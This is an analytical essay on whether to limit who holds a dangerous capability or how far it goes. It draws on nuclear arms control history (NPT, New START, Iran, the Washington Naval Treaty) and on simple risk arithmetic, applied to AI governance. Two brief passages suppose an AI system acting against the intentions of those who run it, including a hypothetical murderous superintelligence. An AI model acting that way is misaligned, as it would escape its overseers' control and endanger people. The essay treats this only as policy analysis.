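# Limiting Who Holds a Dangerous Capability or Limiting How Far It Goes: Nuclear, Biological and Digital Precedents and Their Use for AI

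## Two ways to limit a dangerous capability

Governments that fear a technology can restrict who gets it or how far anyone takes it. Nuclear treaties have done both. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text is published by the UN disarmament office UNODA, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and all other members promise not to acquire them. It does not limit how many warheads the five may keep. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited the size of both countries' nuclear forces. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers and possess 800 launchers in all, according to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, The New Arab reported that day in *New START treaty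 expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms*.

An access limit, such as the NPT, is a rule or practice that restricts which actors may acquire or use a capability. A ceiling, such as New START was, limits how powerful, large or numerous a capability may become, whoever holds it. A holder here means any state, company, group or person able to use the capability. Arms control has older terms for what these limits try to stop. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a capability to new holders, and vertical proliferation is growth in the size or power of what existing holders have. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) wrote that nuclear weapons had proliferated only vertically in the first 35 years of the nuclear age, while horizontally they had spread slowly, to seven states counting India and Israel.

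The same distinction appears in writing on AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) examines what happens when developers learn to get more out of the same compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. More actors can then afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and each actor can reach a higher level for the same money (the "performance effect"). So a single technical advance can cause both horizontal and vertical proliferation, which rarely happens with warheads.

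Many people in arms control think that spread is the greater danger and that access limits therefore matter more than ceilings. Waltz, who disagreed, summarized the common view: there is some chance that any nuclear state will fire its weapons in anger or set them off by accident, so more states mean more risk. This argument is arithmetical, so it helps to write out the calculation.

### A simple model

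Suppose a capability has N holders. Each has the same probability p of using it catastrophically in a given year, and each acts independently of the others. One holder gets through the year without catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophic use is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected harm in a year is about N × p × h, where h is the harm that one use can do at the level the capability has reached.

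If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophic use in a year is about 0.9% with nine holders, the number of nuclear-armed states today, and about 63% with 1,000 holders. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows p for a nuclear state, let alone for a laboratory or a private person.

John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force officer, used this formula to build a theory of how long civilisations survive. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), the median time before the first catastrophic use is roughly 0.7 divided by N × p. At p = 0.1%, that is about 77 years with nine holders and about eight months with 1,000. The probability p covers every reason a holder might set off the catastrophe, including ineptitude and bad design as well as malice. N counts only those who can both make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on the required scale,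 and good defences lower it.

That last definition is awkward because it makes N depend on how much harm one has in mind. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but Sotos counts only about two holders who could end technical civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A ceiling low enough to keep every arsenal below the civilisation-ending level would also reduce N for that outcome to zero.

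Halving the number of holders, N, reduces expected harm by exactly as much as halving the harm each can do, h. The exception is a capability whose first use ends everything. If it has many holders, halving h helps slightly more, because halving N less than halves the chance of a use. Going from 1,000 holders to 500, for example, lowers the yearly chance of a use from 63% to 39%. The formula alone therefore doesn't support the view that access matters more. That view needs a further premise about how N, p and h behave in the real world, as does a preference for ceilings.

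This is hard to see in arguments that fix one of the terms in advance. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, used his formula to argue that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe deserves more attention than the arrival of a machine far cleverer than any human. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it, the median lifetime of civilisation is 231 years; with 30,000 of them it is 23 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance to the original 3,000 shortens the median by only 28 days. But every holder in this calculation can already end civilisation, so the level of capability is fixed at its maximum and only the number of holders matters.

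### Premises that favour limiting access

People who put access first often believe that later holders are more dangerous than earlier ones, so that p rises as a capability spreads. Waltz lists the usual reasons for thinking this of states: new nuclear powers may be less responsible, less content with the existing order, or less competent, and some have unstable governments. For individuals, the worry is statistical. The Aeon essay *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, which presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thinking on dangerous inventions, describes a hypothetical technology that lets small groups easily cause mass destruction. It argues that some fraction of any large population would choose to do so, out of hatred, nihilism or some other motive. If that fraction were one in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of including at least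 one such person would be about 1% among 1,000 randomly chosen holders and about 63% among 100,000. One is enough, because a holder who acquires the capability in order to use it has a p of 1.

Waltz rejected the premise for states. He argued that nuclear weapons make governments "exceedingly cautious", because a state that attacks a nuclear power can win little and may lose everything. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest, he later went further, arguing that nuclear weapons would make weak states especially careful and that Iraq would behave more cautiously with the bomb than without it.

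Even if Waltz was right that p falls as nuclear weapons spread, it doesn't follow that spread is harmless. When a tenth holder joins nine others, total risk falls only if everyone's p drops by more than a tenth. Brito and Intriligator (1996) made the general point in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* that a theory can't say whether more nuclear states mean more or less deliberate nuclear war unless it predicts how much each state's probability changes, which most theories in economics and political science cannot do. They thought accidents and other inadvertent acts were probably the dominant factor anyway. Caution helps prevent accidents, but much less than it helps prevent attacks. Waltz's argument seems strongest against the idea that new nuclear states are reckless, and weak as a reason to ignore how many nuclear states there are.

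The case for access limits can also rest on h. If harm levels off as a capability advances, a basic version is already catastrophic, and a ceiling on advanced versions prevents little additional harm. American planners in the 1960s worked with estimates that followed this pattern. An *Editorial Note* by the US State Department records Pentagon estimates of what a retaliatory strike would do to the Soviet Union. One hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Two hundred would kill 21% and destroy 72%. A ceiling that cut the delivered force from 200 warheads to 100 would therefore have reduced deaths by less than a third, and the smaller strike would still have been one of the worst events in history. On these figures, keeping one more country from getting its first hundred warheads looks far more valuable. However, the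 figures cover only direct effects on a single country, and the comparison changes when other effects are included.

Access may also be easier to verify than level, because finding out whether a state has a weapon at all is simpler than finding out how many it has and how good they are. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give this some support. They find that simple rules have generally done better than complicated ones, and that a limit on software is particularly hard to police because a state can update the software after an inspection. But their history also includes ceilings that states could check. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever the warhead, because outsiders could observe a missile but could not easily see what it carried.

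Lamberth and Scharre also observe that arms control gets easier as fewer parties are needed. A ceiling between two superpowers needs only those two to agree, while an access limit needs the cooperation of every possible supplier and, ideally, of the states it shuts out. They doubt that anyone could "bottle up" AI because it is already too widely available. Whether an access limit is easier to verify than a ceiling probably depends on the technology.

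The remaining premise for limiting access is deterrence. A few known holders watch one another, and each can expect punishment if it attacks. In the formula, p stays low as long as N is small. Lamberth and Scharre regard reciprocity, the fear that an opponent will answer in kind, as the main reason states respect limits on weapons. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Reciprocity requires an opponent that can be identified and that fears retaliation, so it cannot work on an anonymous group or on a person who does not mind dying. However, Waltz used the same mechanism to argue that a gradual spread among states would be tolerable. The premise therefore supports access limits most strongly at the point where a capability passes from governments to non-state actors, that is, to groups and persons not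 acting for any government.

### Premises that favour ceilings

The case for ceilings begins from the opposite claim about h, that harm grows steeply with the level reached. Here the nuclear evidence comes from studies of famine. In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues, in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled six wars that would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would dim the sun and ruin harvests across the world. CBS News, in *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, summarised the two ends of the range:

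| Weapons used | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 4,400 | 360 million | over 5 billion |

The larger war uses 44 times as many weapons and kills roughly 19 times as many people. Harm per weapon therefore still falls, as it did in the Pentagon's estimates, but total harm does not level off anywhere near the first hundred weapons. The difference in deaths between the two rows is most of humanity, and the rise in harm is even steeper if the collapse of organised society counts as worse than the sum of the deaths. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that a rival team, Reisner and colleagues, expects less soot and milder consequences. If that team is right, much of the nuclear evidence for a steep curve is lost. The nuclear figures do not establish the shape of the curve for pathogens or AI.

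Another view is that the capability itself is dangerous, whoever has it. A virus can escape from a careful laboratory. An AI system might act against the intentions of the people who run it, which is called loss of control, and their good character would not help much. But accidents alone don't establish this premise, because nine accident-prone holders are still worse than one, so limiting access still does some good. The argument requires p to be high already for the first holder, because then excluding others does little to reduce the risk.

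Sotos, for example, considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, and calculates that it is as dangerous as about 50,000 of his biologists. He finds this reassuring because he thinks 50,000 dangerous humans are likelier and would come sooner. But adding that one machine to his world of 3,000 biologists cuts the median lifetime of civilisation from 231 years to about 13. If such a machine is possible, no list of approved owners would deal with it, and the effective limit would be on what anybody builds. Sotos partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the best defence against superintelligence is a civilisation materially incapable of building it. Although his calculations focus on the number of dangerous people, his main recommendation is also work on h, since he wants to reduce the harm that weapons, biotechnology and other dangerous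 tools can do in anybody's hands.

Leaks are a further reason to worry about the top level. An access limit assumes that the favoured holders can keep the capability to themselves, which the Manhattan Project failed to do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spying undermined the project's secrecy, and his inference that an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would also have rivals close behind it. Even without spies, falling costs spread a capability, though more slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes three developers of different sizes and an unnamed Capability X. The biggest spender reaches it first, while the others improve but fall short; as efficiency keeps improving, developers with smaller budgets can reach it too. On this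 premise, the h of today's frontier (the most capable systems existing at a given time) will be within reach of a large N some years later, and the only sure way to prevent a capability from spreading is for nobody to build it. Rising efficiency also weakens some ceilings, because a cap on the compute that goes into a model will allow a more capable model every year.

Finally, the few who hold the capability may abuse their position. N × p × h omits this harm, because a monopolist can coerce others without causing a catastrophe. Waltz mentions nuclear blackmail as one of the uses of force. Hatz finds repeated complaints in the literature on AI that arrangements based on a "club" of advanced states risk hardening the division between members and outsiders, as critics have long said of the nuclear order. Excluded states may also refuse to cooperate. One study in her review concludes that the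 Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance.

This worry is in some tension with the hope that a few known holders will deter one another. Deterrence requires at least two holders, so an access limit so successful that it leaves only one also removes the rival who might have kept that holder in check.

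Each of the eight premises is true for some technologies and false for others. Governments and laboratories have tried one kind of limit or the other on nuclear weapons, warships, smallpox, pathogen research, encryption, computer chips and now AI models, and the premises can only be tested against that record. The record will not always separate them, because some limits restrict both who holds a capability and how far it goes. A universal ban, such as those on biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, allows no holders and sets the permitted level at zero. Export controls, which require a permit before goods or knowledge go abroad, often apply only above a threshold, such as a certain missile range or computer speed, so they restrict access only to the upper part of the scale. When a mixed limit like these holds, its success is not evidence for access limits alone or for ceilings alone.

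## Nuclear weapons: keeping the number of armed states small

### How spread became the priority

The first plan to control nuclear weapons applied to every country. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would make bombs, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator, and the United States would give up its own weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the American weapons destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. Much of the dispute was about the interim period, when the United States would still have bombs while other countries were under inspection. The talks had failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Britain followed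 in 1952 and France in 1960.

Ireland then proposed a much narrower resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1961. It asked nuclear states not to hand over weapons or the information needed to make them, and asked all other states not to make or acquire them. Baruch's plan would have set the permitted level at zero for everyone, whereas the Irish resolution was purely an access limit and let existing arsenals stay. The NPT later took over the resolution's two requests almost unchanged.

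In March 1963 President Kennedy warned at a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In the simple model set out earlier, with an illustrative 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophic use per holder, 25 holders have a 71% chance of at least one such use in 50 years, and nine have a 36% chance. On those assumptions, stopping at nine roughly halves the risk but still leaves it higher than people would accept from a power station.

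China's nuclear test in October 1964 made Kennedy's forecast look plausible, because a poor country had built a bomb and neighbours such as India and Japan might follow. President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, how much the United States should sacrifice to prevent further spread. In January 1965 the committee rejected the alternative of tolerating a few more nuclear powers if they were friendly. It held that even a primitive arsenal in friendly hands would weaken American security, and that prevention justified difficult decisions elsewhere.

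One such decision concerned the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. The US government had hoped the fleet would satisfy West Germany without giving it nuclear weapons of its own, but the Soviet government would not accept a treaty that allowed the fleet. Johnson did not adopt the committee's report at once, but his government had abandoned the fleet by the end of 1966, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

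### The bargain and its enforcement

Under the NPT, most countries renounce nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a two-tier deal in which the five recognised nuclear states, in return, work towards disarmament, as Article VI requires, and help the others obtain peaceful nuclear technology. Safeguards on material, inspections, controls on suppliers, and security guarantees reinforce the renunciation.

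A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track these materials. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion, and raising that share takes a plant full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant has to extract it from the used fuel. Each non-nuclear member declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's accounts. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It cannot stop anyone itself, but its task is to notice a loss of that size while other governments still have time to act.

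After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they had been checking declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a voluntary additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples.

After India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group makes exports conditional on safeguards and discourages the sale of enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology. Security guarantees, by contrast, reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without a bomb partly because the United States promised to defend them. That promise also gave the United States leverage. When South Korea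 tried to buy a plutonium-extraction plant from France in the 1970s, Washington let it know that the alliance was at stake, and Seoul gave up the purchase.

The offer of peaceful nuclear technology may have undermined other efforts to limit the number of armed states. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Some of them probably sought reactors because they were already considering a bomb, which would exaggerate the effect. But India's reactor shows that the danger was real, and that the inducement used to persuade states to accept an access limit can also weaken that limit.

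### Who has the bomb, and who gave it up

Nine states have nuclear weapons today:

| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | recognised nuclear state |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | recognised nuclear state |
| Britain | 1952 | recognised nuclear state |
| France | 1960 | recognised nuclear state |
| China | 1964 | recognised nuclear state |
| Israel | none acknowledged; armed since about 1967 | never joined |
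| India | 1974 | never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | announced withdrawal in 2003 |

*Durable Institution Under Fire* reports that more than 30 states have at some point explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the delegations negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s expected many more nuclear powers than exist today.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then scrapped them. It had made six by the end of the 1980s, dismantled them under President F. W. de Klerk, and joined the NPT in 1991. Its security had improved as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, and the white government was preparing to hand over power. The treaty probably gave the government a respectable way to complete the disarmament it had decided on for other reasons.

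When the Soviet Union broke up, it left nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, including about 1,900 long-range ones in Ukraine. All had been returned to Russia by 1996. Most accounts of non-proliferation count these three cases as successes, and they were important ones. But Moscow had kept the launch codes, so the three states did not fully hold the weapons and could not yet use them. That made it easier to prevent the three states from becoming nuclear powers.

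Efforts to keep nuclear technology secret have sometimes failed. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private firms, and Libya also received drawings of a warhead. One well-placed employee was enough to defeat the secrecy around a whole technology, much as Soviet spies had done at Los Alamos. The controls still had some effect on access to material, however. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had no working enrichment plant despite years of purchases.

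North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. Inspectors found in 1992 that its plutonium accounts did not add up, and long negotiations followed. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal weeks later, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, observes that no other country has left the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. Both statements are true, but the second makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was, because North Korea made its first plutonium in a reactor it ran as a member and left before it tested. The inspectors detected the problem, but the governments they alerted could not agree on a remedy that worked.

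### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran may be repeating that sequence. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day and the United States soon joined in, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The agency estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further. Little enrichment remains to be done, because natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the unwanted uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 60% has fewer than one.

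Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed plants ever since. A second American and Israeli war against it began in late February 2026, and the worst fighting was over by April. In September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any Security Council measure, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

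In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The whereabouts of a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). By then, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A senior lawmaker told the Fars news agency that withdrawal bills are ready but await a decision by the state's leadership, as TASS reported in *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

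Nobody outside Iran can say how far the strikes set back its nuclear program. They destroyed or badly damaged its three enrichment plants, which must have slowed it somewhat. But before June 2025 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian facilities almost daily, and now the agency does not know where the enriched uranium is. Force seems to be better at removing the means of production than at removing an existing stock.

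The dispute also prevented agreement at the NPT's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence under which Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward. He then sought agreement on a procedural decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

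The conference faced obstacles besides Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear states, which agree on little else, worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. The drafters also removed a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently at Russia's insistence. The failure to agree did not change any state's legal duties, and the treaty still has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031. A failed review harms an access limit less than a member state with an unverified stock of near-weapons-grade uranium does. But the meeting showed that the major powers no longer act together on the spread of nuclear weapons, as they would have to in the Security Council to enforce the treaty.

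### Would more nuclear states be worse?

All this effort assumes that additional nuclear states are dangerous. Waltz made the best-known argument that they need not be, and it goes further than the caution he is usually cited for. He began by distinguishing defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which leaves the attack possible but makes the punishment unbearable. He argued that nuclear weapons are poor for defence but excellent for deterrence. The closer an attacker comes to a large victory, the more surely it invites retaliation. A country fighting for its own territory also usually has a stronger will than one trying to annex it, and both sides know this.

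Waltz contrasted the Cuban missile crisis with the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered carelessly in 1854 because they expected an easy win. He thought that nuclear weapons also make strength easier to judge, because one side's better missiles do not make the other side's useless, whereas a new battleship could make older ones obsolete. He thought both points applied to new nuclear states as well as to the superpowers. He expected 10, 12 or 18 nuclear states "someday" but considered it fortunate that they were emerging slowly.

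The political scientist Scott Sagan became Waltz's main opponent. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, sets out three conditions that both camps accept for stable deterrence. Rivals must not attack while a state is still building its arsenal, the arsenal must be able to survive a first strike, and nobody may fire a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz's side thinks these conditions are easy to meet because nuclear weapons are small and movable, and an attacker unsure of destroying them all will not dare to strike.

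Sagan replied that nuclear weapons are handled by military organisations, which have biases of their own. He argued that officers tend to favour preventive war, and that they neglect both the survival of their forces and protection against accidents. His evidence comes largely from the United States, which has the best-funded nuclear force in the world. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer stopped them on the runway. In a later book with Waltz, Sagan argues that new nuclear states will have worse controls than the United States had.

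Waltz and Sagan also disagreed about the Kargil War of 1999, the one war between nuclear states. India and Pakistan fought it a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and over 1,000 soldiers died. Waltz had claimed that nuclear states never fight each other. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan cited the war as a counterexample and argued that nuclear weapons had caused it, because Pakistani generals believed their arsenal would protect them while they slipped troops into Indian-held Kashmir. Waltz thought the war supported his view, because the fighting stayed small and confined to disputed territory. Both readings fit the facts, since deterrence seems to have helped start the war and then limited it.

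Sagan also complained that Waltz's essay did not contain the word "terrorism". He pointed out that jihadists, left-wing radicals and apocalyptic cults have all tried to get nuclear weapons, and that every additional arsenal gives them another possible source. This is the weakest point in Waltz's case, because the threat of retaliation does little to deter such groups, even if it makes the governments whose weapons they might steal cautious.

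The attacks on Iran are relevant to the remaining condition. Waltz acknowledged that a nuclear state might be tempted to destroy a hostile country's weapons programme before it matured, and Israel and the United States have now twice gone to war with Iran with that as a stated aim. Part of the danger of nuclear spread therefore arises before a new state has the weapons.

Knopf adds that a theory that is right nine times out of ten would outperform most rivals in social science, but might be a terrible guide to policy if the tenth case is a nuclear war. Since expected harm depends on the rare failures, Waltz could be wrong to be relaxed about the number of new nuclear states even if he is right about most of them.

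### What the statistics can tell

Several researchers have tried to settle the matter statistically, usually by comparing pairs of states year by year to see whether those with two, one or no nuclear members get into more disputes and wars. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found evidence for both sides. When only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons, disputes and wars are more likely. When both have them, the odds of war drop sharply, although there seemed to be more room for conflict short of war. Political scientists call this combination the stability–instability paradox.

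The estimated drop was implausibly large, implying that pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2013) traced this to a computational error. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reran the analysis with a more suitable method and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They also found no significant difference in low-level conflict after accounting for each pair's history before it acquired nuclear weapons. Most nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, such as distance and the damage any war between great powers would cause.

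Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict, though not more wars. They thought the most likely explanation was that a state with the bomb widens its interests and quarrels with countries it had previously left alone. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalysed their data with different assumptions about how comparable pairs of states are, and the effect became less robust. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) find that indirect conflict is significantly more likely between two nuclear states, and suggest that results have been mixed because earlier datasets left it out.

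A rough calculation shows why the answers keep changing. Counting from each state's first test, and from 1967 for Israel, the nine nuclear powers had about 1,600 pair-years in which both states were armed by 2025, and one war between them, Kargil. Even if the pair-years are treated as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is, one war in 1,600 pair-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.002% and 0.35% a year, a roughly 200-fold range. No method can produce a firm answer from so little data, and there are no cases at all of nuclear use in war between such states. The data do count against the strongest version of Waltz's claim, that nuclear weapons have been shown to keep the peace between their owners, but they do not show that he was wrong. They also contain almost no information on accidents.

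### Did the treaty slow the spread?

Researchers have also tested whether the NPT helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied 13 quantitative studies, of which six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS reproduces the tally in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

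Selection makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. States that don't want nuclear weapons lose nothing by joining the NPT, while states that do want them have reason to stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to adjust for how inclined each state was to join. They still found that states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

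That is better evidence than a plain comparison of members with non-members, but it depends on measuring the inclination correctly, and governments try to hide a private interest in a bomb. The treaty also has 191 parties, which leaves very few non-members to compare. Some of the treaty's effects, such as stricter export rules, reach non-members too, so comparing the two groups will not show them.

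CSIS names two plausible ways the treaty could have limited proliferation, both from Fuhrmann and Lupu's work. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what neighbours are doing, which makes cheating less attractive, and membership affects domestic politics. The first is probably important. A government that can see that its rival has no weapons programme has less reason to start one, and many governments in the 1960s were watching one another for signs of a programme. The treaty very likely helped, alongside American guarantees and the expense of developing weapons. No one knows how many more nuclear states there would have been without it.

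### An unequal rule

India has always said that it stays out of the NPT because the treaty is unequal, and Indian officials have called it nuclear apartheid. The treaty does treat states unequally, and later practice made this worse. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules and opened civilian nuclear trade to it. A country that had refused the treaty and built weapons thus got much of what members had received for giving them up. At the 2026 conference, Iran's delegate complained that two possessors of nuclear weapons had attacked his country, which has none.

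Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, answered the charge in a 1985 article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. He did not deny the inequality, but argued that a state without nuclear weapons can reasonably prefer an unequal world with few nuclear powers to an equal one with many, because it would be less safe in the equal one. If Brazil and Argentina had both built bombs, for example, they would have been equals, but each would have had a nuclear-armed neighbour. Most governments seem to agree, since they have stayed in the treaty for half a century despite having the right to leave.

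The defence holds only to the extent that non-nuclear states are secure. Ukraine returned its warheads in exchange for assurances that Russia broke in 2014. Libya's leader gave up his nuclear programme, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him eight years later. North Korea built its weapons, and nobody has invaded it. None of these cases is clear-cut, but a government deciding whether to forgo the bomb will notice the pattern. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the 2026 conference that the nuclear states are wrong to assume they can neglect their side of the bargain while others keep theirs.

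### Why access could be controlled at all

The limit has held better than Kennedy expected, in large part because nobody can make a nuclear explosive without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI may or may not share. Producing either material takes industrial facilities, specialised parts that few companies make, and usually years. Suppliers can refuse to sell the parts. Satellites can detect construction, and inspectors can find uranium particles by swabbing a wall long after the equipment has gone, which is how they came to question Iran about sites it had never declared. Terrorist groups have so far had no chance of making the material themselves, so keeping the bomb from them has mostly meant guarding states' existing stocks.

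The other reason is that even a basic nuclear weapon is decisive. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was so simple in design that its makers did not test it first. A state with a few such weapons that can survive an attack gets most of the benefit of deterrence, so acquiring the first few changes its position far more than any later improvement does. It therefore made sense to set the limit at the first bomb. That limit is also fairly clear, since a state either has enough material for a weapon or does not.

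These advantages apply more to making the material than to storing it. Enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and a few hundred kilograms fit into canisters that a lorry can carry. Inspectors can vouch for such a stockpile only if they have monitored it continuously, and they have not seen Iran's since June 2025.

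## Ceilings on nuclear arsenals and on warships

Because the NPT does not cap existing arsenals, ceilings on them had to come from separate agreements, mostly between Washington and Moscow. The best earlier precedent is a treaty limiting battleships, which were about as important to the great powers of 1921 as long-range missiles were to later ones.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger fleets. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap a list of existing ones, and fix the ratio between their navies. Five powers signed a treaty along these lines in February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America,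 the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), allows no capital ship above 35,000 tons and no gun above 16 inches in calibre. It also gives each navy a total:

| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also limited access. Members could not give or sell warships to a foreign navy, or build ships above treaty size for non-members.

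The ceiling stopped navies from building ships they had planned. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, and the cancelled British designs included battleships with 18-inch guns. For five years the system seemed to work beautifully, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, with navies scrapping ships exactly as the treaty directed and finance ministers cutting their budgets. The best evidence that the size limit mattered is the battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began in 1937, after the limit had lapsed. It had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

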